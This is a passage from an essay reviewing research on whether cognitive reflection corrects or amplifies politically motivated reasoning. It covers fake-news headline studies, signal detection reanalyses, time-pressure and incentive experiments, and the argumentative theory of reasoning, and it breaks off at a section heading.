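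Party identity affected people's reasoning even after the researchers controlled for prior beliefs, but they found no evidence that this effect was larger among sophisticated people. The effect of the prior beliefs themselves did grow with sophistication, fairly consistently. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers also used several measures of sophistication besides the CRT, including tests of verbal and numerical intelligence, scientific reasoning and political knowledge, and found similar results for all of them.

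We would expect this if reflective people are better at noticing when a result conflicts with other things they know, but also if they double-count their prior beliefs more than other people do. The finding explains the widening gap by prior beliefs rather than political loyalty, but it doesn't show that reflective people use those beliefs well.

The researchers grew more confident over time. Tappin (2018) included a version with five studies in his doctoral thesis, *At the Intersection of Moral Psychology and Belief Formation*, and concluded only that the evidence was "undiagnostic" about whether sophistication helps people reason in favour of their political identity. The published paper's "no evidence of an effect" is compatible with that conclusion. The published result is a good reason to stop citing the older experiments as proof of amplification, but a weaker reason to believe that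 amplification doesn't happen.

Controlling statistically for prior beliefs can also make the effect of political motives look larger or smaller than it is. A question or two about the facts measures a person's prior beliefs only roughly. Party identity will pick up some of what the questions miss, because supporters of different parties have read different things. Some of the effect attributed to motive after the control may therefore come from prior beliefs. But if party loyalty shaped those beliefs, controlling for them also removes some of the motive's effect.

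Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment with tables of figures helps somewhat with the first problem, because the party-based gap barely shrank when they controlled for participants' prior beliefs. The correct answer to their question did not depend on prior beliefs, so a gap of that size is hard to attribute to fair reasoning.

Newer work suggests that the answer may depend on the topic. *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* (Cefala, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) found that people with higher cognitive ability were better overall at reaching the correct answer when it went against their own position. On some topics, however, higher ability went with more motivated answers, a pattern that an average across topics could hide. The researchers suggest that complex topics provoke more motivated reasoning than simple ones. But a person's position combines what she believes with what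 she wants, so splitting the results by position doesn't separate the two.

### Where the priors come from

Defenders of the motivated account can accept all of this and still ask why partisans hold such different priors. A conservative may weigh a new climate study fairly against his existing beliefs, but he may hold those beliefs because he spent ten years dismissing other studies. Controlling for his prior then hides the motive that shaped it. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, raise this possibility and its reverse, that people may want a policy because they believe it works.

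Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto that measures prior beliefs and political motives separately. Participants said whether they thought a policy was effective, which is a prior belief, and whether they supported it, which is closer to a wish. They then judged the methods of a fictitious study, some knowing its result and others not. Those who didn't know the result couldn't favour it, so their judgements provided a baseline. Both prior beliefs and wishes biased the judgements. This is good evidence that motive contributes to the bias, though it doesn't show where the prior beliefs came from.

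Whether it is rational to judge unwelcome evidence more harshly depends partly on how a person acquired her prior beliefs. In the debate that Hutmacher and colleagues review, some argue that people generally have reasons for their outlook and so are entitled to expect more flaws in arguments against it. Others reply that a prior belief is a poor guide if a person acquired it by trusting only the sources she liked, and that she should judge a study's methods without regard to its conclusion. No experiment can settle which standard is right, because the question is how people ought to reason. The practical difficulty remains under either standard. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports on three experiments in which people's prior beliefs affected their evaluations of arguments more than the quality of the arguments did.

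If reflective people build their priors from one-sided evidence, the first reply is strong. In *The effects of ideology and cognitive reflection on evidence gathering behavior*, Justwan and Baumgaertner (2025) studied what people choose to read. They asked 583 Americans to judge whether cash bail reform affects crime. Participants read that 100 large cities had stopped requiring most defendants to pay for release before trial and that 200 had not. They could then open up to ten pieces of evidence, and opened about four on average.

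Four of the pieces formed a table like the one in the skin cream problem, showing how many cities with and without the reform had seen crime rise and how many had seen it fall. The figures were invented and showed no effect, with crime rising in 63 per cent of each group. A person who opens only one of the four, such as the number of reformed cities where crime rose, can't make a comparison. The model's estimated chance of opening only one fell from 22.8 per cent among people with no correct CRT answers to 5.6 per cent among those with all seven. High scorers were also more likely to open at least three of the four. Education and political knowledge made no clear difference once the researchers had accounted for reflection and ideology.

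Other pieces gave the opinions of leading Democrats, leading Republicans, the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the National Rifle Association. Of the people who looked at any of these, 38 per cent looked only at their own side, 13 per cent only at the other side, and 49 per cent at both. More reflective people looked at a broader range, unlike Taber and Lodge's knowledgeable students, who mostly kept to their own side.

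The study covers one topic, and the researchers did not preregister it. The scoring is also flawed. Participants already knew that one group had 100 cities and the other had 200, so they could compare the rates using two well-chosen figures, but anyone who stopped there was counted as having gathered only part of the evidence. The labels on the statistics didn't show which side the numbers supported, so nobody could avoid an unwelcome figure before seeing it. Outside an experiment, people can often guess a report's conclusion from its publisher's name, and only the choice of expert opinions in this study came close to this.

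## Who believes false political headlines

People on social media often decide whether to believe a story after seeing only its headline, a picture and the name of a website. In the three months before the 2016 American presidential election, the 20 most popular fabricated stories on Facebook drew more likes, comments and shares than the 20 most popular real ones, according to a count that Pennycook and Rand cite. Many commentators blamed motivated reasoning, and thought people were talking themselves into believing stories that flattered their side. Pennycook and Rand suspected that most believers had not stopped to think. Their 2019 paper is the best-known evidence for the correction hypothesis.

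### Lazy, not biased

In January 2017, 802 workers on Mechanical Turk rated the accuracy of 30 headlines, shown as Facebook posts, on a four-point scale. Half the headlines were true and half were false. Ten suited Democrats, ten suited Republicans and ten were not political. The false ones came from the fact-checking website Snopes and included a story that Hillary Clinton had been drunk on election night. Participants also took a seven-question version of the CRT and said whether they preferred Clinton or Donald Trump as president. That summer, another 2,644 people did the same with 24 political headlines, which brought the total to 3,446 participants.

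Pennycook and Rand measured discernment by subtracting each person's ratings of false headlines from their ratings of true ones, after putting both on a common scale. The table gives the correlations of CRT scores with discernment and with belief in the false headlines alone.

| Group | Discernment, congenial | Discernment, uncongenial | Belief in false congenial headlines | Belief in false uncongenial headlines |
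|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton supporters, first study | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Trump supporters, first study | 0.20 | 0.23 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Clinton supporters, second study | 0.23 | 0.19 | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| Trump supporters, second study | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.14 | −0.17 |

More reflective people were better at telling true headlines from false ones, whichever side the headlines favoured. They also tended to be less likely to believe false headlines that suited their politics, although the correlation of −0.08 among Trump supporters in the first study could be due to chance. Pennycook and Rand thought the amplification hypothesis predicted the opposite. The correlations are modest, but the one between CRT scores and overall discernment remained when the researchers accounted for age, gender, education and conservatism. In the first study, it also remained when they left out headlines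 people remembered seeing.

Pennycook and Rand had a second reason for the slogan "lazy, not biased". In both studies, people were better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines suited their politics than when they didn't. Pennycook and Rand took this as evidence against motivated reasoning in general, and concluded that people fall for fake news "because they fail to think".

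The researchers analysed the 44 political headlines individually, using a separate group's earlier ratings of how likely each was to be true and which party it favoured. People with higher CRT scores were more likely to disbelieve implausible headlines and, less clearly, to believe plausible ones. The correlation between a headline's plausibility and the effect of reflection was about 0.8 for supporters of both candidates, while the headline's political slant made no significant difference. Reflective people seem to consider whether a story sounds likely, which works well when the false stories are outlandish. Pennycook and Rand suggest that this is why reflection might not help with climate science, where most people don't know enough to judge what is plausible.

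An analysis in the paper's appendix is slightly less favourable to the researchers' conclusion. Among both candidates' supporters, reflection lowered belief in uncongenial headlines a little more than belief in congenial ones. This difference was much smaller than the difference for plausibility, and it was statistically significant only among Trump supporters. The evidence is weak because the researchers could not fit a model that allowed for differences between individual headlines. But it raises the possibility that reflective people are both more accurate and more partisan.

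### True events in slanted headlines

Fabricated stories are often so implausible that even a motivated reader would struggle to defend them. Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond “fake news”*, therefore added hyperpartisan headlines, which report real events in a misleading or one-sided way. One, which began "Trump Says Stupid Things On Fox", referred to a real admission by Trump but left out what he had said.

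The researchers recruited 996 people from Mechanical Turk and 977 from Lucid, a survey service that matches its samples to the American population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Each person saw ten true, ten false and ten hyperpartisan headlines, half favouring one party and half the other. Some participants, chosen at random, said whether each headline described a real event "in an accurate and unbiased way", and the others said whether they would share it. Pennycook and Rand had asked everyone both questions, but people become choosier about what they share after being asked about accuracy.

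Ross and colleagues found no evidence that reflective people were more likely to accept false or hyperpartisan headlines that suited their politics. Reflective people were better at distinguishing true headlines from false and hyperpartisan ones in most comparisons, and were not worse in any. They were also not generally more willing to share misleading headlines.

This extends the earlier finding to a more common kind of misleading news, but the question about accuracy combined judgements of truth and neutrality. A reflective Democrat could believe everything the headline about Trump implied and still answer "no", because a headline that calls someone's remarks stupid is obviously not neutral. Spotting a headline's slant is also easier than forming a balanced view of the event behind it.

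### Separating discernment from bias

Signal detection theory shows a more basic limitation of discernment scores. Psychologists developed the theory to study how well people pick out a faint signal from noise. Applied to headlines, it assumes that each headline seems true to a reader to some degree, and that she calls it true if that degree passes her threshold. She can go wrong because true and false headlines seem similarly true to her, or because her threshold is too high or too low.

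Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, explain how to estimate the two separately. The hit rate is the share of true headlines that a reader calls true, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false headlines that she calls true. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. The reader's sensitivity, or ability to tell true from false, is then

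*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

and her response bias, which measures where she sets the threshold, is

*c* = −[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)] / 2.

A reader with a *d′* of zero can't tell true headlines from false ones at all. A positive *c* means she is reluctant to call headlines true, and a negative *c* means she is quick to call them true. If she is politically biased, her *c* will be lower for headlines that suit her politics than for those that don't.

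The next table applies the formulas to two invented readers, one casual and one careful.

| Reader and headlines | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, congenial | 69% | 50% | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Casual, uncongenial | 50% | 31% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Careful, congenial | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Careful, uncongenial | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |

For the careful reader's congenial headlines, *z*(0.93) is about 1.5 and *z*(0.31) is about −0.5, so *d′* is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 and *c* is −(1.5 − 0.5)/2 = −0.5.

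The careful reader judges all four kinds of headline more accurately than the casual one. She is less likely to believe even congenial falsehoods (31 per cent against 50), so a study of people like these two would find the kind of correlations that Pennycook and Rand reported. But her two thresholds differ by 1.0, twice the casual reader's 0.5. She also believes 62 per cent of all congenial headlines and 38 per cent of uncongenial ones, a congeniality gap of 24 points, compared with 19 for the casual reader.

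Batailler and colleagues criticise the "lazy, not biased" conclusion because Pennycook and Rand treated poor thinking and partisan bias as rival explanations, although both can operate in the same person. Nor is bias ruled out when people are better at telling true headlines from false ones if the headlines suit their politics, since they may know more about their own side's news and still give it too much credit. In a later review, *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) distinguish three influences on judgements of truth: sensitivity (the ability to tell true information from false), a general threshold for calling anything true, and a tendency to favour information that agrees with one's views.

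Batailler and colleagues then reanalysed Pennycook and Rand's data. Sensitivity rose with CRT scores, as the original paper had concluded. But in both studies, people set a lower threshold for judging congenial headlines true than uncongenial ones. This gap did not change significantly with CRT scores in either study or in the combined data. Reflective people were more accurate and about as partisan as everyone else, which fits a constant gap better than either of the main hypotheses.

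Pennycook and Rand (2021) describe a measure of overall belief, which averages a person's belief in true and false news, and compare it to response bias. Calculating this average separately for congenial and uncongenial headlines would show the difference in belief between the two, which their discernment scores leave out.

How much bias contributes to belief in falsehoods, compared with difficulty telling true from false, may vary by subject. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, by Nahon and her co-authors, reports that how differently people treated statements for and against COVID-19 vaccines predicted their belief in misinformation better than their ability to tell true statements from false ones did. The explanation "lazy, not biased" may therefore fit belief in fabricated election stories better than belief in vaccine misinformation.

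### The 2024 meta-analysis

A small change in the congeniality gap is hard to detect in one or two studies. In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) pooled the original data from 31 American experiments, with 11,561 participants and 256,337 judgements of headlines, and analysed them using signal detection theory. They also used the CRT to measure reflection, which they call analytical thinking.

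Their results on discernment agree with Pennycook and Rand's. Analytical thinking had a strong positive effect on sensitivity (0.66, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.52 to 0.81). More analytical people were also a little more inclined to call any headline false. Formal education had no clear effect on sensitivity, but more educated people were slightly more inclined to call headlines true.

People had a lower threshold for calling a headline true when it was politically congenial (an effect of 0.29, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.37), but congeniality made no clear difference to how well they told true headlines from false ones. The shift in threshold was larger among more analytical people (an interaction of 0.16, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.24). Sultan and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reflection", and it is what the milder form of the amplification hypothesis predicts.

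The table gives rough estimates of what this means for an average headline, calculated from the published coefficients. It compares people one standard deviation below and above the average CRT score. "Congenial" means one standard deviation above the average on the researchers' scale of political agreement, and "uncongenial" means one standard deviation below it. The estimates leave out the effects of congeniality on sensitivity, which were small and uncertain.

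| Headlines called true | Lower CRT | Higher CRT |
|---|---|---|
| True, congenial | 73% | 79% |
| True, uncongenial | 65% | 67% |
| False, congenial | 40% | 24% |
| False, uncongenial | 32% | 14% |
| Average gap between congenial and uncongenial | 8 points | 11 points |

Higher scorers are more accurate on every kind of headline, and much better at rejecting false headlines that suit their politics. Their partisan gap is also about three points wider. The meta-analysis therefore supports the correction hypothesis on accuracy and the milder amplification hypothesis on bias, but the effect on accuracy is far larger. It contradicts the stricter prediction that reflection makes people more likely to believe false headlines that suit their politics.

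Sultan and colleagues recommend treating the interaction with caution because it is small. They point out that a small effect could explain why many earlier studies missed it, but not why some large ones did. They preregistered the meta-analysis but did not include a hypothesis about the interaction. Eight of the 31 studies had no CRT scores, so they filled in the average. Sixteen had no ratings of the headlines' political slant, and they used the language model GPT-4 to rate the headlines in all 31. Its ratings agreed with existing ones 88 per cent of the time. Errors from the filled-in scores and GPT-4's ratings would more often hide an interaction than create one, but they make its size less certain.

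The name "motivated reflection" also assumes an explanation that the data can't confirm, because a threshold can depend on prior beliefs as well as wishes. Suppose a reader expects a proportion *p* of congenial headlines to be true. In the standard version of signal detection theory, she will make the fewest mistakes if she sets her threshold at

*c* = −ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] / *d′*.

If *p* is 0.7, the best threshold is −1.69 for a reader with a *d′* of 0.5, but only −0.42 for one with a *d′* of 2. A reader who judges individual headlines well has less need for a general expectation about which side's news is true. If everyone had the same expectations and used them well, the gap between the thresholds would therefore shrink as discernment rose. Sultan and colleagues found the reverse. Reflective people may have had firmer expectations about which news to trust, relied on those expectations too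 heavily, or been more affected by loyalty.

Familiarity is another possible explanation. People were much more likely to call a headline true if they recognized it, and they probably see more congenial than uncongenial news. If reflective people follow political news more closely, some of their wider gap could come from recognizing more of their own side's stories. Only six of the studies asked about familiarity, so the main analysis doesn't account for it.

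### Education and political knowledge in Germany

American headline studies usually divide people into two parties and test them with stories that fact-checkers happened to investigate. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, instead wrote factual claims for German adults and used the answers to measure each person's bias. They tested 30 claims on 446 people, kept 20 and gave those to another 1,359 people.

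Half of the claims were about climate change and energy, and half were about migration and domestic security. The correct answer suited the political left for ten claims and the right for the other ten. For example, it is true that making an electric car takes more energy than making a combustion-engine car, which suits the right. It is false that Germany emits much less carbon dioxide per person than China, and rejecting that claim suits the left. Since the correct answer could be "true" or "false" for either side, someone who called every claim true would not automatically look biased.

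The bias index is

*b′* = *z*(share correct on right-congenial claims) − *z*(share correct on left-congenial claims).

Someone who gets eight of the ten right-congenial claims correct and five of the ten left-congenial ones scores 0.84 − 0 = 0.84, a bias towards the right. A negative score indicates a bias towards the left. Unlike *c*, the index compares accuracy on the two sets of claims.

Stolp and colleagues looked at both the direction of the bias and its absolute size. The table shows the correlations in the larger sample. A negative correlation in the first two columns means people with more education or knowledge leaned further left.

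| Measure | Direction, climate and energy | Direction, migration and security | Size, all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | −0.16 | −0.23 | 0.01 |
| Political knowledge | −0.16 | −0.06 | 0.15 |

Better-educated people leaned slightly further left, but their bias was about as large as other people's. Politically knowledgeable people had slightly larger biases, but political knowledge accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the size of the bias. This is at most a weak version of the effect Taber and Lodge found among American students. Stolp and colleagues did not use the CRT, so their results are not direct evidence about reflection.

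The size of the bias is also difficult to measure, because a score of zero means no bias only if the left-congenial and right-congenial claims are equally hard. The average score was −0.23 on climate and 0.50 on security. Germans may be biased to the left on climate and to the right on security, or some sets of claims may have been easier than others. If the right-congenial security claims were easier, an unbiased person would score above zero and a left-leaning one might score zero. People's politics predicted which claims they got right even after accounting for the difficulty of each claim. This is good evidence that the index reflects political differences, but it doesn't establish which score is neutral.

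The researchers had also chosen the 20 claims partly because answers to them differed by political orientation in the first sample. This makes sense for a test of individual differences, but it means results from them probably overstate how much politics affects people's accuracy on facts in general.

Stolp and colleagues reject the view that bias comes from a lack of knowledge, and suggest that it operates "not despite thematic competence but often because of it". Their data fit the first point reasonably well, but the second goes too far. Bias had a correlation of only 0.01 with education and 0.15 with political knowledge, which gives little reason to think that competence causes it. The bias index had an estimated split-half reliability of only 0.65 in the first sample, so the true correlations may be somewhat stronger. The reliability of *d′* was 0.23, too low to conclude much about whether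 people who are better at judging claims are more or less biased.

Because Germany has many parties, the researchers could check whether the bias follows party loyalty, as accounts of identity-protective cognition often suppose. Age, sex and party identification explained 28 per cent of the variation in *b′*. Adding people's political values raised this to 47 per cent. When the researchers entered the values first, party identification added only two percentage points. But the questions about values included one on whether people worried about climate change and another on whether they worried about more foreigners coming to the country. These worries are close to opinions on the subjects of the test, and people with such opinions may have read more of the facts that support them.

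## Experiments that make people deliberate, alone or with opponents

Comparing people with high and low scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) can't show what reflection itself does, because the two groups differ in other ways, possibly including the accuracy of their first impressions. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, found that high scorers were better at telling true headlines from false ones even when they had only a few seconds to answer, although their advantage grew when they had longer. So some of the difference that researchers attribute to reflection in surveys exists before people have deliberated.

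Experimenters can avoid this problem by controlling how much people think. If the amplification hypothesis is right, the partisan gap should be wider when people are free to think than when they are hurried. If the correction hypothesis is right, the extra thinking should mainly remove mistakes.

### A fast answer, then a free one

In the two-response design, each person judges the same item twice, first quickly and then without time pressure. Bago and colleagues used it with about 600 of the 1,012 people they recruited from Mechanical Turk. These participants memorized a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid, then had seven seconds to judge whether a political headline was accurate while remembering the pattern. Remembering the dots takes up working memory, which deliberate reasoning needs. The participants then saw the headline again, with no dots or deadline, and gave a final answer.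 They judged 16 headlines this way. Half of the headlines were true, and equal numbers favoured each party. The other 400 or so participants answered only once, without constraints, to test whether giving a quick answer first affects the final answer.

When people had time to think, the odds that they would call a false headline accurate fell by about a third, while their belief in true headlines hardly changed. A pre-test with 623 people and non-political headlines had given a similar result. People believed headlines that suited their politics more than headlines that didn't, and the gap was about the same in their hurried and final answers. Bago and colleagues concluded that deliberation corrects mistakes and does not increase partisan bias.

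The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is stronger than for the second. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the partisan gap for false headlines was 0.21, and thinking changed it by an estimated 0.004, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.17. Because the gap was small, that interval includes changes that would nearly double it or nearly remove it.

An unplanned comparison gives more support to the correction hypothesis. People under time pressure were more likely to believe false headlines of either slant, and less likely to believe true headlines that went against their politics, than people who answered once without time pressure. Time pressure made no difference to belief in true headlines that suited their politics. Time to think therefore seems to have reduced people's bias against unwelcome true headlines.

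For headlines that went against their politics, people who had first given a hurried answer were less accurate in their final answers than people who answered only once. They apparently stuck to some of their first impressions, so comparing a person's two answers may understate how much thinking can improve accuracy.

### Thinking longer about climate change

Arguments about climate science are harder to judge than fabricated headlines. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) asked Americans to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 with six arguments, three for and three against the view that humans are causing harmful warming. The arguments came from a website that collects both sides of public disputes, and they mentioned no parties or politicians. Some participants had to memorize dots and answer within 28 seconds, while others had no constraints. The first study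 had 1,007 participants. The second had 1,266, of whom the researchers excluded 289 for failing an attention check.

The researchers also asked people whether they thought human activity was changing the climate and, in the second study, how serious the risk was. This let them separate belief from party. The two were only moderately correlated (0.34 in the first study and 0.44 in the second), and most Republicans in both studies accepted that humans were changing the climate.

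The table shows how many points higher or lower agreement was among people who were free to think than among those who were hurried.

| Participants and arguments | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Believers, arguments against climate change | −8.1 | −8.5 |
| Deniers, arguments against climate change | +13.2 | +10.1 |
| Believers, arguments for climate change | +1.5 | +0.1 |
| Deniers, arguments for climate change | +3.1 | +0.3 |

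The changes in the first two rows are statistically significant, and those in the last two are not. With more time, people judged arguments against climate change more in line with what they already believed. The same was true among Republicans. Those who denied climate change agreed with these arguments about 14 points more when they had time to think, while those who accepted it agreed about 6 points less. Once the researchers accounted for belief, thinking did not significantly increase the effect of party in either study (p = 0.77 and 0.79).

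The central finding about prior beliefs therefore holds up, but only for arguments on one side of the dispute. The finding about party is less precise than readers might infer from those p-values. In the second study, the effect of party was 5.8 points on the statistical model's scale, and the estimated change with deliberation was 1.3 points. The published p-value implies a margin of error of about nine points around that change, so deliberation could have greatly increased the party effect or eliminated it.

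Bago and colleagues suspected that deliberation made no difference to how people judged the arguments for climate change because people had heard them before and already had an opinion. To test this, they asked another 4,733 people how familiar each argument was. Deliberation had strengthened the influence of prior belief on people's judgments more when the argument was less familiar (a correlation of −0.64 across arguments).

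A person who judges a new argument by what she already knows may be reasoning fairly, as the earlier Bayesian examples showed, or she may be looking for a way to keep her opinion. The researchers acknowledge that their results fit both explanations. They prefer the first, partly because they would expect someone defending a belief to put most effort into familiar arguments, on which her views are presumably firmest. But a practised defender already has replies to familiar arguments and needs extra time only for new ones, so the familiarity result is weak evidence against the second explanation.

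Whichever account is right, thinking longer moved people who denied climate change further from the scientific consensus. In *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?* (2022), which also used the two-response design, deliberation instead improved judgements of unfamiliar conspiracy theories among people strongly inclined either to believe or to reject such theories, but not among people in between. If deliberation only brought judgements into line with a person's outlook, it should have made the believers less accurate.

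In all of this work, the deadlines may have been too short for slower readers in the hurried groups to finish. The seven-second deadline was the average time people took to read a headline in a pre-test, and the 28-second deadline was about the average for a climate argument. Someone who has read only half of an argument may not know which side it is on, so her rating will have little to do with her beliefs. Part of the apparent effect of deliberation could therefore come from having time to finish reading.

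### Deadlines and payments

In *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021) let 1,211 Swedish participants study the description of each problem for as long as they liked before showing them a table of figures like the one in the skin cream experiment. They gave some participants, chosen at random, 45 seconds to interpret the table and set no limit for the rest. One table showed crime falling in communities that took in refugees, and another showed companies with gender quotas performing worse than others.

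People who thought of themselves as Swedes more than as world citizens were 14 percentage points less likely than others to read the refugee table correctly. People who put equality above employers' freedom of choice were 13 points less likely than others to read the quota table correctly. Neither division predicted accuracy on a third table, about skin lotion. The deadline lowered accuracy by about 18 points on the refugee table and 7 on the quota table, but did not significantly change either gap.

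The differences that did appear were in the direction the amplification hypothesis predicts. For each step on the six-point equality scale, accuracy on the quota table fell by 5.7 points among unhurried people and by about 2.9 points among hurried ones (p between 0.05 and 0.1). The refugee gap also shrank slightly under time pressure. But people who run out of time may guess, and guessing narrows any gap, so a smaller gap under pressure doesn't show that unhurried people used their time to defend their side.

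Strömbäck and colleagues also report that numerate people were less biased about refugees and more biased about quotas, and conclude that the role of analytical ability depends on the topic. Their regression table gives little support for this. The two interaction coefficients have opposite signs, but each is only about one and a half times its standard error, and neither is significant even at the 10 per cent level.

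Participants with a deadline took a median of 32 seconds per problem, and those without one took 56 seconds. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when someone takes an interest in refugee policy and returns to the figures over several weeks.

Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to think without hurrying or interrupting them. It may also stop them from giving answers they don't believe. A Democrat who knows that unemployment fell under a Republican president might say in a survey that it rose, to express her dislike of him. According to research quoted in the blog post *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, paying for correct answers reduced the differences between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions by about 55 per cent in one experiment and 60 per cent in another. When the researchers also paid people for admitting that they didn't know, the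 differences were about 80 per cent smaller than among unpaid people. Much of the partisan gap in surveys may therefore come from people cheering for their side or guessing. If reflective people are better at working out which answer suits their side, some of their greater polarization in surveys could be cheering too.

A reward announced after people have studied the evidence can change only what they report, while one announced beforehand can also change how carefully they study. Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022) built their experiment in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19* around this difference. In May 2021 they showed 3,050 American adults a table about mask mandates and infections, after telling 2,034 of them that they would earn a dollar for reading it correctly. Among the 1,016 who were offered no such reward, accuracy rose by an estimated 4.4 to 4.8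 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in how congenial the figures were. The gap is modest, but Maguire and colleagues had found no significant gap with COVID-19 tables the previous autumn.

Even when people are told about a payment early, it could improve their accuracy in two ways. A dollar might lead a person to work out the rates, or to report an unwelcome answer that she had already worked out. Only the first involves more reflection. People who are offered a payment also learn that there is a correct answer and that somebody will check it, which is seldom true when they think about politics on their own.

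### Prompts to think and ratings of confidence

Other researchers have asked people directly to think harder. In *And the Next Thing You Know*, Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch (2025) studied slippery slope arguments, or arguments that a small step will lead to disaster. One of their examples was that a man who spends an extra $5 today will spend an extra $20 tomorrow and soon be broke. In Study 7, 501 people rated how logical six such arguments were on a nine-point scale. Half of the conditions encouraged deliberation by having participants read instructions to think carefully, tick a box promising to do so, and wait ten seconds for the rating scale to appear.

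The average rating was 4.00 with these prompts and 4.49 without them, a fairly small effect (0.30 standard deviations). Among the 141 conservatives, ratings were 4.00 with the prompts and 4.97 without them. Among the 239 liberals, the difference was about 0.2 points and was not significant. The researchers had predicted a larger effect on conservatives because they expected conservatives to rely more on intuition, but the difference in effect between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.105).

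None of the six arguments was political, so nobody had a party's conclusion to defend. All six were also weak, so we can't tell whether people told to think carefully became better at judging arguments or just harsher on all of them, including sound ones. The instructions may also have suggested to them that the arguments contained a flaw.

Asking people how sure they are, which may seem a milder way to encourage reflection, can have the opposite effect on their opinions. In *Rating our certainty*, Double, Pinkus and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 200 people each. In the first, participants rated how much they liked 30 paintings from −10 to 10, and about half also rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. In the second, they rated their agreement with 20 general statements about life and society, such as that many factors determine a person's behaviour. In the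 third, they estimated when the paintings were made, on a 21-point scale from 1500 to 2000.

The researchers measured extremity by squaring each answer's distance from the midpoint. The figures here are square roots of the published averages, which are easier to interpret. People who rated their confidence were typically 5.1 points from the midpoint when judging paintings, compared with 4.7 for the others, and 6.5 compared with 6.1 when judging statements. For dates, they were typically closer to the midpoint than the others, at 4.7 points compared with 5.0. Double and colleagues suggest that asking people how confident they are encourages them to stand by their answers on matters of taste or opinion, but reminds them how little they know about matters of fact.

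The evidence is weak because the three p-values (0.046, 0.039 and 0.040) are all just under 0.05. The standard deviations printed for the first experiment are also too large for the reported *t* of 2.01. They would give a *t* of about 1.1, perhaps because they describe single ratings rather than each person's average. The statements about society were not partisan, and participants took only about six seconds over each answer. Still, the experiments give a reason not to treat a question about confidence as a neutral measurement, or as a substitute for asking people to examine their reasons.

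Overconfidence can also make people slower to learn. Cefala and colleagues gave people in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom a news quiz, then let them revise their answers after seeing informative but imperfect hints. Among people who overestimated their scores, those who overestimated more responded less to the hints. Participants were also less willing to give up an answer that suited their views. Seeing one-sided news can't fully explain this reluctance, because the hints gave them the other side.

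### Reasoning as a tool for argument

In all of these experiments, people thought alone. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber regard thinking alone as an unnatural use of reasoning. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they argue that reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments and not for correcting one's own beliefs.

Their argument starts from a problem in communication. People gain a great deal from what others tell them, but others may be mistaken or lie. Listeners therefore need to be wary, and a wary listener will reject some true and useful claims because she doesn't trust the speaker enough. Arguments help both of them, because the listener can accept a claim on the strength of the speaker's reasons without having to trust him.

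If reasoning evolved for this purpose, people should reason differently as speakers and as listeners. A speaker wants to convince, so he should look for reasons on his own side. He should also be content with fairly weak ones at first, because his listener will point out any flaws that matter to her and he can then improve his case without having to anticipate every objection. A listener can lose by accepting bad arguments or rejecting good ones, so she should be demanding and reasonably fair. On this account, favouring one's own side is a normal feature of producing arguments, and it does little harm when somebody who disagrees is there to reply. A person thinking alone gets no reply and may only pile up reasons for what she already believes.

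Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested the contrast between speakers and listeners in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). People solved logic problems and wrote down their reasons. They then evaluated other people's answers and reasons, but one of the arguments was actually their own, presented as somebody else's. Many people didn't notice. Among those who didn't, more than half in each of two experiments rejected the argument they had given a few minutes before, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong. This is strong evidence that people apply lower standards to their own arguments, at least when they have no stake in the answer.

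Groups also do much better than individuals on some logic problems. Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave students a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9 per cent of the students who worked alone solved it, compared with 75 per cent of small groups. Similarly, Ballarini and Sloman found that numerate people who saw competing interpretations of tables of figures could recognize a correct one that went against their beliefs.

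Political arguments fit the theory less well. Taber and Lodge's knowledgeable students were in the role of listeners, yet almost all their thoughts about opposing arguments were hostile. Mercier and Sperber can reply that a person who already has a firm opinion treats an opposing argument as a challenge and starts producing arguments of her own. That may be true, but it limits the claim that people are good critics of others' arguments. They seem to be good critics when they have no strong opinion or when a correct answer is easy to recognize once explained, and neither condition is common in politics or ethics.

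Experiments on "mere thought" support the warning about thinking alone. In the 1970s Abraham Tesser and his colleagues found that people who spent no more than a few minutes thinking about a person or a social issue often ended up with a more extreme opinion, although they had learned nothing new. Someone who thinks about a question for years, however, will come across objections in books and conversation, and may learn to raise them herself. The evolutionary part of the theory is harder to test than the behaviour it predicts, because people could have learned the same habits from a lifetime of arguing.

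### A weekend with political opponents

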